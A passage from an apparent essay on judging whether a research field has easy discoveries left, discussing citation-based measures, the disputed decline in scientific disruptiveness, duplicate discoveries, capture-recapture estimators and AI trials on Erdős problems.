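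Chu and Evans caution that their analysis can't rule out other causes. The main one is age, since fields tend to grow as they get older. A small field might also try several approaches until it finds a productive one, and the papers that established it might then attract more researchers. In that case the fixed set of famous papers would help cause the growth.

Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, tried to separate size from age by following each subject over time. With calendar year held constant, ten times as many papers raised the top-50 correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would therefore add about 0.18, but the headline figures differ by 0.49. Much of that difference may come from age and from lasting differences between subjects. Size still seems to matter, because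 the same researchers cited the most famous papers more often when their field was larger.

### Has science become less disruptive?

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. They scored about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents for disruptiveness. Average scores fell by around 90 percent, to near zero, according to the summary in *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026). If the finding is right, it seems to support the view that the easy discoveries are gone.

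*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traces the decline in disruptiveness to papers with no recorded references. A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a disruption score of exactly 1, although the averages still included them. In SciSciNet, an open database used for comparison, 97 percent of papers with that score had no references on record. Holst and colleagues checked a random sample of the original documents and found that 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents cited earlier work that the databases had failed to record.

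Such papers made up a larger share of the older records, so the early decades had more false perfect scores. When Holst and colleagues removed every paper with a score of 1, the decline for papers almost disappeared. The decline for patents shrank but remained.

A separate criticism, made by Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, is that reference lists have lengthened so much that disruption scores would drift towards zero whatever happened to science. The Economist reports that when they reanalysed the data, they found disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

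In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied to their critics by reanalysing the critics' data without the papers that had no references. The average paper's disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also fitted the critics' statistical model to their own data and found a fall of 0.082, which they compare to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They objected to the critics' data too, because about a fifth of the SciSciNet records they could match were not research. The database included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several Dr. Seuss books, which cite nothing.

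That reply makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to missing references, but the comparisons may exaggerate it. Most scores are bunched near zero, so a small change in a paper's score can move it past many others in the ranking. The gap to Nobel-winning papers is also a doubtful basis for comparison if, as Kim and colleagues found, those papers' scores depend largely on their citation and reference counts.

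Park and colleagues have a better answer to the point about Nk. They still found a decline when they calculated the index without Nk, which rules it out as the only cause. Scores in randomly shuffled citation networks stayed flat, but this is weaker evidence about the shift from Ni to Nj, because papers that cite at random would seldom cite both a paper and its sources, however long their reference lists were.

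*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. The critique's softened title now says that data errors "can partially drive" the decline. The critics' university, VUB (2026), still reported that correcting the errors removes almost all of the decline, but added that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, answered that more than 100 studies have found a decline, some without using citations. One study in the inventory *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) used a measure designed to resist changes in the number of references, and found a decline in physics from about 1960.

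The dispute was still open that autumn. Curry and Waltman blame part of the trouble on the Web of Science, whose owners did not allow Park and colleagues to share the data. *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026) suggests that a compromise is possible and quotes Funk as saying that citations are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure". In November, *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* tested several well-known versions of the index against two basic standards and found none that met both. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) rejects all the versions in recent use because every version depends on how people cite.

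This dispute doesn't matter much to a student choosing a field, because even if Park and colleagues are right, an average across all of science over 65 years can't show whether one particular field has easy wins left. Park and colleagues also mention studies that found disruptiveness rising in young or fast-changing fields, including AI and fetal surgery. Those findings would fit the advice to look for young fields, but they depend on the same kind of contested measure.

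### Forecasting growth and collapse

In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023) tried to use citation patterns to predict sudden losses of attention in 28,504 small areas of biomedicine. They suspected that an area is more likely to lose attention if its citations come mostly from people who work closely together, because outsiders may have tried its ideas and found that they didn't work.

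To test this, they placed papers on two maps, one of research topics and one of scientific collaborations, and measured how far each area's papers were from the papers that cited them. They counted an area as collapsed if its two-year drop in citations was in the bottom 0.5 percent of all two-year changes. By that definition, 4,480 areas (about 16 percent) collapsed.

Areas whose citations came from close collaborators were more likely to collapse the following year. Areas with citations spread one standard deviation less widely than average had 74 percent higher odds of collapse than areas with citations spread one standard deviation more widely than average (95 percent confidence interval, 44 to 111 percent). The effect is substantial but not precise enough to guide a career by itself. If an area with a wide audience had a 1 percent chance of collapsing in a given year, a comparable area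 with a narrow audience would have a chance of about 1.7 percent. A student who avoided every narrow area would mostly be avoiding areas that were not about to collapse.

Joining an area at the wrong time seems to reduce a scientist's later output. Scientists who first published in an area just before it collapsed published less over the next five and ten years than those who had entered earlier. Funding changed more slowly than attention. More than 80 percent of the collapsed areas had papers that acknowledged new grants after the collapse, so continued funding is poor evidence that an area is healthy.

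Reisz and colleagues had more success in predicting which individual papers would last. They took 814 physics papers that had at least 200 citations by the end of 2005 and used the pattern of early citations to predict which would still be heavily cited ten years after reaching 200. Given one paper that lasted and one that didn't, their method ranked the lasting one higher about 90 percent of the time. But they tested it only on papers that were already successful, and a newcomer wants to know about results that don't exist yet.

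They also simulated how physicists would spread their citations over older and newer work. Using data up to 1995, they predicted the pattern for 2015 with an average error of about 21 percent for papers from the latest 30 years. They assumed that the number of papers would keep growing at its usual rate. That may be reasonable for physics as a whole, but in a small field a newcomer would want to predict the growth rate itself.

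A smaller study, Stewart, Rivas and Vuong's *Structure in scientific networks* (2017), looked at the 100 most-cited older papers in each of three areas of optics. Plasmonics was growing fast, work on the photorefractive effect was fading, and research on Brillouin scattering had revived after a slow period in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In the growing and reviving areas, papers that cited the leading work also cited more work from elsewhere. Because the study covered only three areas and their outcomes were already known, it can't show how well this pattern would work as a forecast. Brillouin scattering is still a useful example, because someone who judged it by its publication counts in 1990 might have concluded that it was finished.

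### Attention versus exhaustion

All these measures track what researchers pay attention to. They are evidence of saturation only if researchers stop changing what they cite, or stop citing a field at all, because they have found most of what is there. Both can also happen for other reasons.

A stable list of famous papers can mean that a field has good tools. The most-cited article in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a way to measure small quantities of protein, and it has topped the list every year since 1982. Chu and Evans, who give this example, admit that nobody would call molecular biology stagnant over that period. Biologists kept citing the method because they kept using it to find other things. Several of the physics papers that Reisz and colleagues identified as lasting milestones also describe methods of calculation.

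Chu and Evans worry that researchers are missing "fertile new paradigms" because they are locked into overworked areas, which is nearly the opposite of concluding that a field is exhausted. If they are right, a field where the same papers are the most cited every year could have many easy wins just outside the topics those papers made popular. A newcomer might find them without much trouble but struggle to get anyone to read the result. In terms of the three kinds of success, the work could be true and useful but hard to publish.

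Ossification is weak evidence of exhaustion because Chu and Evans found it in large fields generally, and a field's size predicts it fairly well. Learning that a large field has a stable top 50 therefore adds little to knowing that the field is large. Ossification would be stronger evidence if it were much more common in exhausted fields than in productive ones.

A collapse in attention is just as ambiguous. Kang and colleagues' main example is research on repairing hearts with stem cells, where the cardiologist Piero Anversa and collaborators published results that drew enormous interest. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce them, and journals eventually retracted more than 30 papers. The field lost attention because prominent results were false, but researchers who had used more rigorous methods and found reproducible effects suffered as well. Many people stopped citing the field even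 though it still contained some real discoveries.

Papers and citations can also keep increasing while a field gets harder, just as astronomers found asteroids faster even though the remaining ones were harder to see.

### Why the measures work worst on young fields

Citations are least informative in young fields, where newcomers most need help, because scores based on few papers are unstable. Suppose two later papers cite a new paper but none of its sources, one cites both the new paper and one of its sources, and seven cite only its sources. The new paper's disruption index is 0.10. If one of the first two papers had also cited one of those sources, the index would be −0.10. In a field with a few dozen papers, a handful of such choices could change the average.

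The size of a young field also largely determines its results on these measures. If AI safety's roughly 600 technical researchers each produced one or two papers a year, the field would be near the small end of Chu and Evans's range. They would expect a field of that size to have high turnover and about half of its papers to score above zero. Those figures wouldn't show that the field still had easy wins, because they are typical of small fields in general, including any that are small because people have given up on them.

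The Web of Science subjects are too broad to show whether a young field is filling up. AI safety papers would be grouped with all other work on artificial intelligence, one of the ten largest subjects. Chu and Evans say that studying smaller areas at scale would require better ways of sorting papers than they had.

The index can also mislead because the first papers in a new field mostly cite work from older fields, and some of that work is very famous. Suppose an early interpretability paper cites a machine learning classic that 50,000 later papers also cite. Even if 150 papers cite the new paper without its sources and only 50 cite it with them, its index is about 0.002, mostly because the classic is so widely cited.

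As a field builds up its own literature, later papers tend to cite a result together with earlier results in the field. More papers then count toward Nj (those that cite both) and fewer toward Ni (those that cite only the newer result), so the index can fall even if good problems are as easy to find as before. An analyst might mistake this fall for a sign that easy wins are running out.

The record is also short. The usual version of the index requires five years of citations, so analysts must wait until 2029 to fully score the mid-2024 work that first extracted features from very large language models. A student who started a PhD in 2024 will probably have finished by then. Two years of data are enough to calculate turnover, but it takes many more years to distinguish a lasting trend from the effect of a few popular papers.

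Finally, some AI safety researchers publish results as blog posts, which citation databases often leave out. A result that appears only in a post doesn't count as a discovery, and the work that builds on it seems to have no predecessor. If a paper cites only posts missing from the database, the database may list it as having no references. One citation would then give the paper a perfect disruption score. Holst and colleagues found the same error in the records of much older science.

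## What does it mean when researchers keep finding the same thing?

Duplicated findings give more direct evidence of how much is left to find than citation records, which show what researchers pay attention to. There may be few results within reach if separate teams keep finding the same ones, and many if their findings rarely overlap. But researchers duplicate each other for several reasons, most of which have nothing to do with a field running out of results.

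Sometimes a new tool or theorem brings a result within reach, and several teams find it at about the same time. Sociologists call this a multiple. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, gives the example of research on prime numbers that lie close together. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım made a breakthrough in 2005 after a stalemate of almost twenty years, and in 2013 Zhang and Maynard each used it to make further advances. Similarly, at least three independent proofs of a theorem about algebraic objects called Moufang loops appeared around 2003, all relying on the same 70-page classification from 1987.

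When researchers independently make many of the same discoveries in a short period, it can mean that their field has just gained easy wins. In 1979, Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups, the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry. Their theorem let others apply a huge classification of the basic groups, which soon settled many conjectures. The mathematician Peter Cameron called these results "low-hanging fruit waiting to be picked".

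O'Nan and Scott's theorem was also a rediscovery, since Camille Jordan had published most of it in 1870. Cameron suggests that people overlooked Jordan's work because it wasn't much use before the classification. Simkin and Roychowdhury trace a longer chain of rediscoveries in *Re-inventing Willis*. In the 1920s Udny Yule explained why a few biological genera contain so many species, using a model in which larger genera gain species faster. Herbert Simon later devised a nearly identical model for word frequencies, and Derek Price used Simon's version in 1976 to explain why a few papers get so many citations. Other researchers found it again in 1992 and 1999, when it became known as "preferential attachment". Mathematicians and scientists have rediscovered a related idea, the branching process, at least six times since the mid-nineteenth century.

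Rediscoveries like these reveal little about how much is left to discover. They mostly show that old work is hard to find, especially when another field has described it in different words. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a change in US patent rules that gives some idea of how much duplication comes from ignorance. The patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted them. Later applications that overlapped with pending ones then fell by 5 to 15 percent.

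Researchers also duplicate each other when they draw from a shrinking stock of results, as in the coupon-collector model. Only this kind of duplication indicates saturation.

Timing can help distinguish the three causes. Duplicate discoveries that follow a new tool should come in a burst and then become rarer. A rediscovery often comes decades after the original, or in a different field. If easy wins are running out, the share of duplicates should rise year after year and across many topics, even if nobody new joins the field.

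Newcomers complicate this, because crowding produces duplicates too. Suppose k teams each pick a problem at random from M equally attractive ones. The chance that a particular team shares its problem with at least one other is:

chance of sharing = 1 − (1 − 1/M)^(k−1)

With 1,000 problems, the chance that a given team works on the same problem as another is about 1 percent with 11 teams and 9 percent with 100. An observer might conclude from this ninefold rise that the problems were running out, even though there were still 1,000.

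### How common are multiples?

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one researcher, are normal, and that a discovery made only once is "the exception requiring distinctive explanation". He had collected 264 multiples, and the psychologist Dean Simonton later spent a decade searching by hand to assemble 1,434. For example, the sequence now called the Bernoulli numbers appeared in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713.

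Merton and Simonton explained the numbers with a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it has many chances to happen and each chance is small. If ideas have an average of one discoverer each, counting a team as one, then 37 percent of ideas have no discoverer, 37 percent have one, 18 percent have two, and 8 percent have three or more. In this model, luck alone can explain why some discoveries have one discoverer and others have several.

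A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that people made only once. Clancy gathered several studies that tried to count both.

| Field and period | What counts as a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US university scientists, 1966 | Somebody else has already published the respondent's current project | 1.2% (about 2.5% over a whole project) |
| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | A rival publishes after a team has finished but before its own result is public | 2.9% of projects |
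| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Two or more papers introduce the same new keyword in the same year | 5.6% of keywords |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office rules on who invented something first | 0.02% of applications |

The oldest figure comes from Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974), which surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) gives the response rate as 89 percent. One question asked how concerned people were that somebody might anticipate their current research, and 1.2 percent chose the answer "I have already been anticipated". Clancy assumes that respondents were halfway through their projects on average, and so doubles the figure to about 2.5 percent for a whole project.

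A 2.5 percent risk of being scooped on any one project can be consistent with Hagstrom's survey, in which 63 percent of respondents said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. At that risk, a scientist would have a 63 percent chance of being scooped at least once over a career of about 40 projects.

The best data come from structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein (2025) could therefore see when two teams had finished the same structure without knowing about each other, as they describe in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. In one case, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited a protein complex on 27 March 2013, and a team in Leiden deposited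 the same complex a week later. Irvine published first. While the Leiden team's paper was under review, they learned of the Irvine structure and found it essentially identical to their own.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 of these races, involving just under 5 percent of 67,297 projects. Merton could reply that most multiple discoveries are never recorded, because researchers abandon a project when someone else publishes first. The Protein Data Bank partly avoids this problem, since it includes finished structures that never appeared in a paper. But it omits teams that gave up before depositing anything, so the true rate is higher than 5 percent by an unknown amount.

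Scientists expect far more duplication than Hill and Stein found. Structural biologists who were surveyed estimated, on average, a 27 percent chance of being scooped between submitting a very promising paper and publishing it. The chance was about 8 percent in the most comparable part of the data, which covers races that led to a paper in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. The biologists may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap, but an adviser's impression that "everyone is working on this" is still poor evidence of duplication.

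The keyword figure is the weakest of the four. Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, looked for technical words that were new to a collection of 6,456 papers. These words were often already in use in other fields, so the method detects borrowed ideas. By Clancy's count, 197 of the 3,488 new keywords that were later reused first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared authors, and Clancy thinks the true share is closer to 2 to 3 percent.

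Painter and colleagues then studied five keywords that appeared every year after their introduction. They judged 19 of the 22 papers that introduced these keywords to be independent. But papers that introduced the same keyword did not always report the same discovery. The five that introduced "triglyceride" in 2009 included one on the lungs of rats and another on diet in Samoa.

For patents, the rate depends heavily on the definition. The 0.02 percent figure counts only formal rulings, of which there were 1,329 among about 6.3 million applications. Clancy also roughly estimated how many patented inventions somebody later reinvented, using applications that examiners rejected because an earlier patent covered the same ground. That estimate was as much as 8 percent over a decade, about 400 times the other figure. It could be too low, because many inventors search the records and drop ideas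 that are already patented, or too high, because some rejected applicants had copied.

If a rate of 2.5 percent is about right, researchers probably have plenty of problems to choose from. In the formula above, a team has a 2.5 percent chance of sharing its problem when there are about 40 equally attractive problems per team. In practice, teams crowd onto the more attractive problems, so the total number should be higher. This estimate is rough because it treats every duplicate as a coincidence between teams that couldn't see each other's work.

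A field where people post early drafts will have fewer complete duplicates than a secretive one with the same number of problems left, because researchers can see what others are doing and change course in time. About 80 percent of the structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed said they rarely or never circulate results before journal publication. Fields can also become more secretive. Hong and Walsh compared Hagstrom's survey of biologists, mathematicians and physicists with a similar one from 1998, and found that the share who did not feel safe discussing current work with everyone in their area had risen from 49 to 72 percent. If duplication rose over those years, growing secrecy might explain it without any shortage of problems.

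### Would somebody else have found it?

Clancy used these rates to ask what would happen to an idea if its discoverer gave up. Suppose a project takes a year, and there is a 2 to 3 percent chance that somebody else publishes it during that time. If the discoverer drops the idea and the yearly chance, p, stays the same, then:

chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years = (1 − p)^20

An idea that somebody drops today has a 54 percent chance of still being unpublished in 20 years if p, the yearly chance that someone publishes it, is 0.03, and a 67 percent chance if p is 0.02. If a typical project takes two years instead of one, p is about half as large, and the range rises to between 74 and 82 percent.

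This is encouraging for a newcomer because it implies that most publishable ideas are not about to be taken. It also implies that many ideas earlier researchers could have pursued are still available, but that depends on the period over which duplication is measured. Hill and Stein's 2.9 percent covers only the wait between deposit and release, which usually lasts two to six months. If the wait is four months, the chance of being scooped is about 8 percent a year, and the chance that nobody else solves the structure within 20 years is only 17 percent. That 20-year figure is 3 percent if the wait is two months and 31 percent if it is six, so in structural biology somebody else would probably finish a dropped project within that time.

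Clancy points out that the yearly chance may also change. It could rise as people fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as the field moves on to other things. This is hard to check because once a discovery is public, the people who could have made it independently usually hear about it, though wars provide some of the few exceptions.

During the First World War, scientists on each side had trouble getting the other side's journals, and the share of their citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85 percent. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike every year until the war ended. If both sides had been working through the same short list of ideas that were ready to be discovered, they should have kept publishing on similar topics.

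Soviet and American mathematicians also went in different directions during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, spent 20 years asking American colleagues about one problem before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. Able American mathematicians had left a productive area nearly untouched for decades. But some ideas crossed the Iron Curtain, and the arrival of Soviet work after 1990 didn't greatly change how many papers American mathematicians published or how often people cited them. The two sides may have shared the most important results, or each may have found them independently.

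### Important ideas attract more people

The biggest weakness in Clancy's first calculation is that it gives every idea the same chance of being published each year. Clancy acknowledges this and tries a 10 percent yearly chance for important ideas, which leaves such an idea only a 12 percent chance of staying unpublished for 20 years.

A field can have many ideas left even after researchers have published almost everything that looked promising. Suppose 10 percent of ideas are popular and have a 20 percent chance of being published each year, while the rest have a chance of about 0.6 percent, so that the average is 2.5 percent. After 20 years, researchers will have published nearly all the popular ideas but only about a tenth of the others. In total, 81 percent of ideas will remain unpublished, compared with 60 percent if every idea had the average chance.

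The evidence supports a difference of this kind. Protein structures in Hill and Stein's races averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for other structures. Some of that gap could come from two teams publicising the same protein. But in related work that Clancy describes, Hill and Stein predicted each protein's citations from what scientists knew before anyone started, and the proteins with higher predictions attracted more teams. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Hagstrom likewise found that scientists with more citations were more likely to have been anticipated.

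Clancy concludes that the main ideas in science have plenty of backup discoverers, but the details do not. The ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance is clear only in retrospect, because few people try them. If everyone recognises an easy win as important, someone is probably already working on it. A newcomer therefore has a better chance with one whose value is less obvious, though it is much harder to judge which of those are worth pursuing.

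If some ideas attract far more people than others, the number of discoverers per idea shouldn't follow a single Poisson distribution. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested this on four sets of multiple discoveries: Merton's, Simonton's, 880 from the Protein Data Bank and 624 they found with the disruption index. In all four, the counts had a long tail, with many more ideas discovered by large numbers of people than a Poisson distribution would produce.

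Li and colleagues' own set of 624 is open to question. They looked for disruptive papers that had displaced the same earlier paper, and treated them as independent versions of one discovery. One of their examples is the double helix, which they credit separately to Watson and Crick and to Franklin and Gosling. That example is doubtful because Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. The disruption index is also unreliable for multiples in particular. Kim and colleagues examined the ten landmark papers on which the index disagreed most with their own measure, and all ten were either part of a simultaneous discovery or part of work that the same authors had split between papers.

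The other three sets don't depend on the index, although Merton and Simonton may have heard more often about discoveries with many claimants. Hill and Stein's figures support the same conclusion, with three or more teams in 5.6 percent of their races. If the number of teams per structure followed a Poisson distribution, a field with so few races would have three or more teams in fewer than 2 percent of them.

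The long tail suggests that some discoveries are close to inevitable. Li and colleagues see it as support for Merton's broader view that discoveries are inevitable, but it is weaker support for that. A discovery with six independent finders was very likely to happen, but that doesn't make a discovery with one finder any more likely.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Biologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is capture-recapture, and the same reasoning works for research findings. The simplest version is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

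estimated total = (size of first list × size of second list) ÷ number on both lists

Suppose one team reports 40 findings about a system, a second team reports 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 percent. If it was equally likely to find everything else, its 30 findings should be 30 percent of the total, so the total is 100. The teams have found 58 between them (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves 42 that neither has seen.

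With lists this short, random error alone means the true total could easily be anywhere from about 65 to 130. The estimate also holds only if the teams work independently, every finding is equally easy to find, the total stays fixed, and somebody can tell when two findings are the same.

When findings come from many people rather than two teams, counting how often each finding appears is more useful. In a bug bounty, for example, a company pays outsiders to report security flaws in its software, and its engineers mark the reports that describe the same flaw. Participants generally can't see one another's unpublished reports, so the data suit these methods better than a collection of journal articles does.

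Suppose a company receives 100 reports of 60 distinct flaws. Forty of the flaws appear once, 12 appear twice, and the remaining 8 account for the other 36 reports. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw:

chance that the next report is new = findings seen once ÷ total reports = 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40

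This works because a report picked at random from the 100 has a 40 percent chance of being the only one to describe its flaw. Such a report would be new to someone who had read the other 99. The 101st report should have about the same chance of being new.

Another method, Chao1, estimates how many distinct flaws there are altogether. It is named after the statistician Anne Chao, and uses the flaws that appeared once (f₁) and twice (f₂):

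estimated total = distinct findings + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) = 60 + 1,600 ÷ 24 ≈ 127

The last term, f₁² ÷ (2f₂), estimates the number of flaws that nobody has reported, here about 67. It follows from the Poisson model that Merton and Simonton used for multiples, if reports of each flaw arrive at the same average rate. If some flaws are harder to find than others, more will be unreported than the formula predicts. The long tail in Li and colleagues' data is a sign of this variation, so Chao1 is best read as a minimum for research findings.

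The true total can be far above the minimum. In the earlier example, two fields looked the same after 50 tries. Each had 10 easy results, but one also had 500 hard results and the other had 5,000 even harder ones. The typical counts after 50 tries would give Chao1 totals of about 140 and 170, but the true totals are 510 and 5,010. The Good-Turing estimates would be 0.52 and 0.54, which are almost exactly right.

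The two methods therefore estimate different things, and Good-Turing, the more reliable one, is often more relevant to a newcomer. It estimates how likely the next piece of work is to produce something new if people keep working as they have been, which is close to the field's current yield. Chao1 tries to estimate everything that remains, including results that would take far more effort than a newcomer could put in. Neither method can detect results that are completely out of reach with current tools, so a low estimate would be evidence of saturation, but not evidence that the field is finished for good.

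Both methods depend on recognising duplicates. Suppose 8 of the 40 flaws that appeared once were really 4 flaws, each described by two people in different words. There would then be 56 distinct flaws, including 32 seen once and 16 seen twice. The Chao1 total would fall from 127 to 88, and the chance that the next report is new would fall from 0.40 to 0.32. Engineers can usually settle whether two reports describe the same flaw by fixing it and testing again. Deciding whether two papers contain the same finding is much harder. Hill and Stein counted two proteins as the same if their sequences were at least 50 percent similar, but few fields have such an objective rule.

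### Shared fashion makes a field look emptier

The most serious problem with using overlap to judge a research field is that researchers don't choose their problems independently. They read the same papers, attend the same conferences and use the same tools, so they look in the same places. Their findings overlap more than independent samples would, so the estimated total is too low.

A field might have 40 possible findings on fashionable topics and 800 on unfashionable ones. The first team makes 24 fashionable findings and 16 unfashionable ones. The second makes 20 fashionable findings and 10 unfashionable ones. Even if each team's findings are a random sample within each group, the teams will share, on average, 12 fashionable ones (24 × 20 ÷ 40) and almost none of the others. Their lists have 40 and 30 findings with 12 in common, as in the earlier example, so the estimated total is again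 100. The real total is 840, so the teams have missed 782 findings, not the 42 that the estimate implies.

Separating the topics before estimating would fix this. The fashionable lists alone give the correct total of 40, which shows that most of those findings have already been made. The unfashionable lists have little or no overlap, which shows that too many findings remain to estimate from samples of that size. For a newcomer, these separate results are more useful than any single number for the field. But somebody has to know which topics are fashionable, and each group needs enough findings to compare.

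This error is especially likely in young fields. Whitty quotes the graph theorist Frank Harary's view that independent discovery is probably the rule "in a field which is growing as rapidly as graph theory". Whitty thinks this happens because a new area attracts many clever people, who separately uncover the same basic truths. Frequent duplication in a field's first years may then show only that newcomers all begin with the basics.

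Duplication is less common when the methods are hard. Whitty argues that mathematicians seldom duplicate proofs that need "big machinery", because only a small group can use it and its members coordinate their work. In 1977 Fiorini and Wilson made a conjecture about colouring the edges of certain graphs, and S. Fisk made the same conjecture at about the same time. A student proved it in a 1998 dissertation, supervised by a leading expert in the machinery the proof required. Whitty thinks there was almost no chance that someone else would prove it at the same time. Low duplication can therefore mean that few people are able to do the work, which would make easy wins harder for a newcomer to find.

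Researchers who follow each other's work can also make a field seem to have more left to find than it does, because they avoid problems that somebody else has already solved and so produce fewer duplicates than independent teams would. If this cut the number of shared findings in the example from 12 to 6, the estimated total would double from 100 to 200. Bug hunters also have a reason to spread out, because companies usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. Groups that follow separate fashions would also overlap too little, as the two sides did during the First World War. The effects of fashion and avoidance could partly cancel out, but nobody can tell by how much from the overlap alone.

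The same caution applies to research ideas from a language model. Someone could ask a model for an idea a thousand times, count the repeats and use Good-Turing to estimate the chance that the next idea will be new. But because every idea would come from the same model, a high rate of repetition would show that the model was running out of answers to that request. The field might still have many good ideas that the model rarely or never produces.

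A fairer sample would need researchers with different training and tools, or someone else to choose what the researchers work on. Either way, it would also need a record of failed attempts.

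## What happens when every problem on a list is tried with the same effort?

In an equal-effort trial, researchers fix a list of problems in advance, try each one with the same budget, and count how many they solve. Published results can't be used to calculate this success rate, because researchers choose problems they expect to solve and usually report only their successes. Suppose 10 of a field's 100 problems are easy, and experienced researchers can usually tell which. They might try 12 problems and solve 9, a success rate of 75 percent, while a newcomer who picked at random would succeed about 10 percent of the time. A trial of all 100 would measure the 10 percent rate and the average cost of a solution. If each attempt cost $300, each solution would cost $3,000, including the failed attempts.

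Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where AI systems can attempt hundreds of problems cheaply and a computer can often check the answers. These trials show what happens when someone works through a whole list of open problems, although the problems an AI system can solve aren't the same as those a student can solve.

### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize for the answer. In early 2023 another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, began collecting them because he had trouble tracking which ones people had solved, and he put the list on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that he hoped modern methods would clear up the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult, interesting ones.

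By 31 October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, explain that "open" roughly meant only that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and found none. They asked GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to search again for every open problem. It found published solutions to ten and noteworthy partial progress on ten more.

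Some of these solutions were very hard to find by ordinary means. The answer to Problem 1043 was in a brief aside between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. A more general theorem had settled Problem 515, but the paper that proved it mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem. When an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. The model had found papers that Bloom didn't know about.

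In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, a team led by Google DeepMind (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) then ran Gemini on 700 problems that the site listed as open, trying to solve them as well as look them up. An AI checker threw out most of the answers and left 212 for human experts, who reached a clear verdict on 200. Of those, 137 were wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but solved the wrong problem, because Gemini had misread the question or the site had misstated it. Only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

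Most of those 13 solutions weren't new. The abstract of the revised paper gives five seemingly new solutions and eight that were already in the literature, while the main text gives four and nine, as does Quanta Magazine. The revision reclassified the solution to Problem 935 as a rediscovery. Either way, Gemini found new solutions to less than 1 percent of the list. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *From Solvers to Research* against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs.

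### A harder list with a fixed budget

Bloom had criticised using his whole list to test AI, because the problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and the attention they have received. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), he picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He chose the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting, and only included those where a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

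Each AI system had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The systems had no internet access or human help, but they could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. Two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none.

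At $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3 percent, a solution costs about $10,000. That estimate is uncertain because the success rate is based on only two successes among 68 conjectures. If the conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 10 percent.

The count also depends on the budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the testing software underestimated the model's costs and let it exceed the $300 budget. The model disproved a third conjecture, Problem 1, at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score, but a budget of $405 would have raised the count from two to three.

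They also made extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. These brought the total to 5 of the 68 conjectures solved and the total cost to over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the standard run. Eleven times the money produced two and a half times as many solutions, although some of it was spent solving the same problems again. GPT-6 Astra made two to five complete attempts at 56 of the 63 unsolved conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed.

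### Comparing the trials

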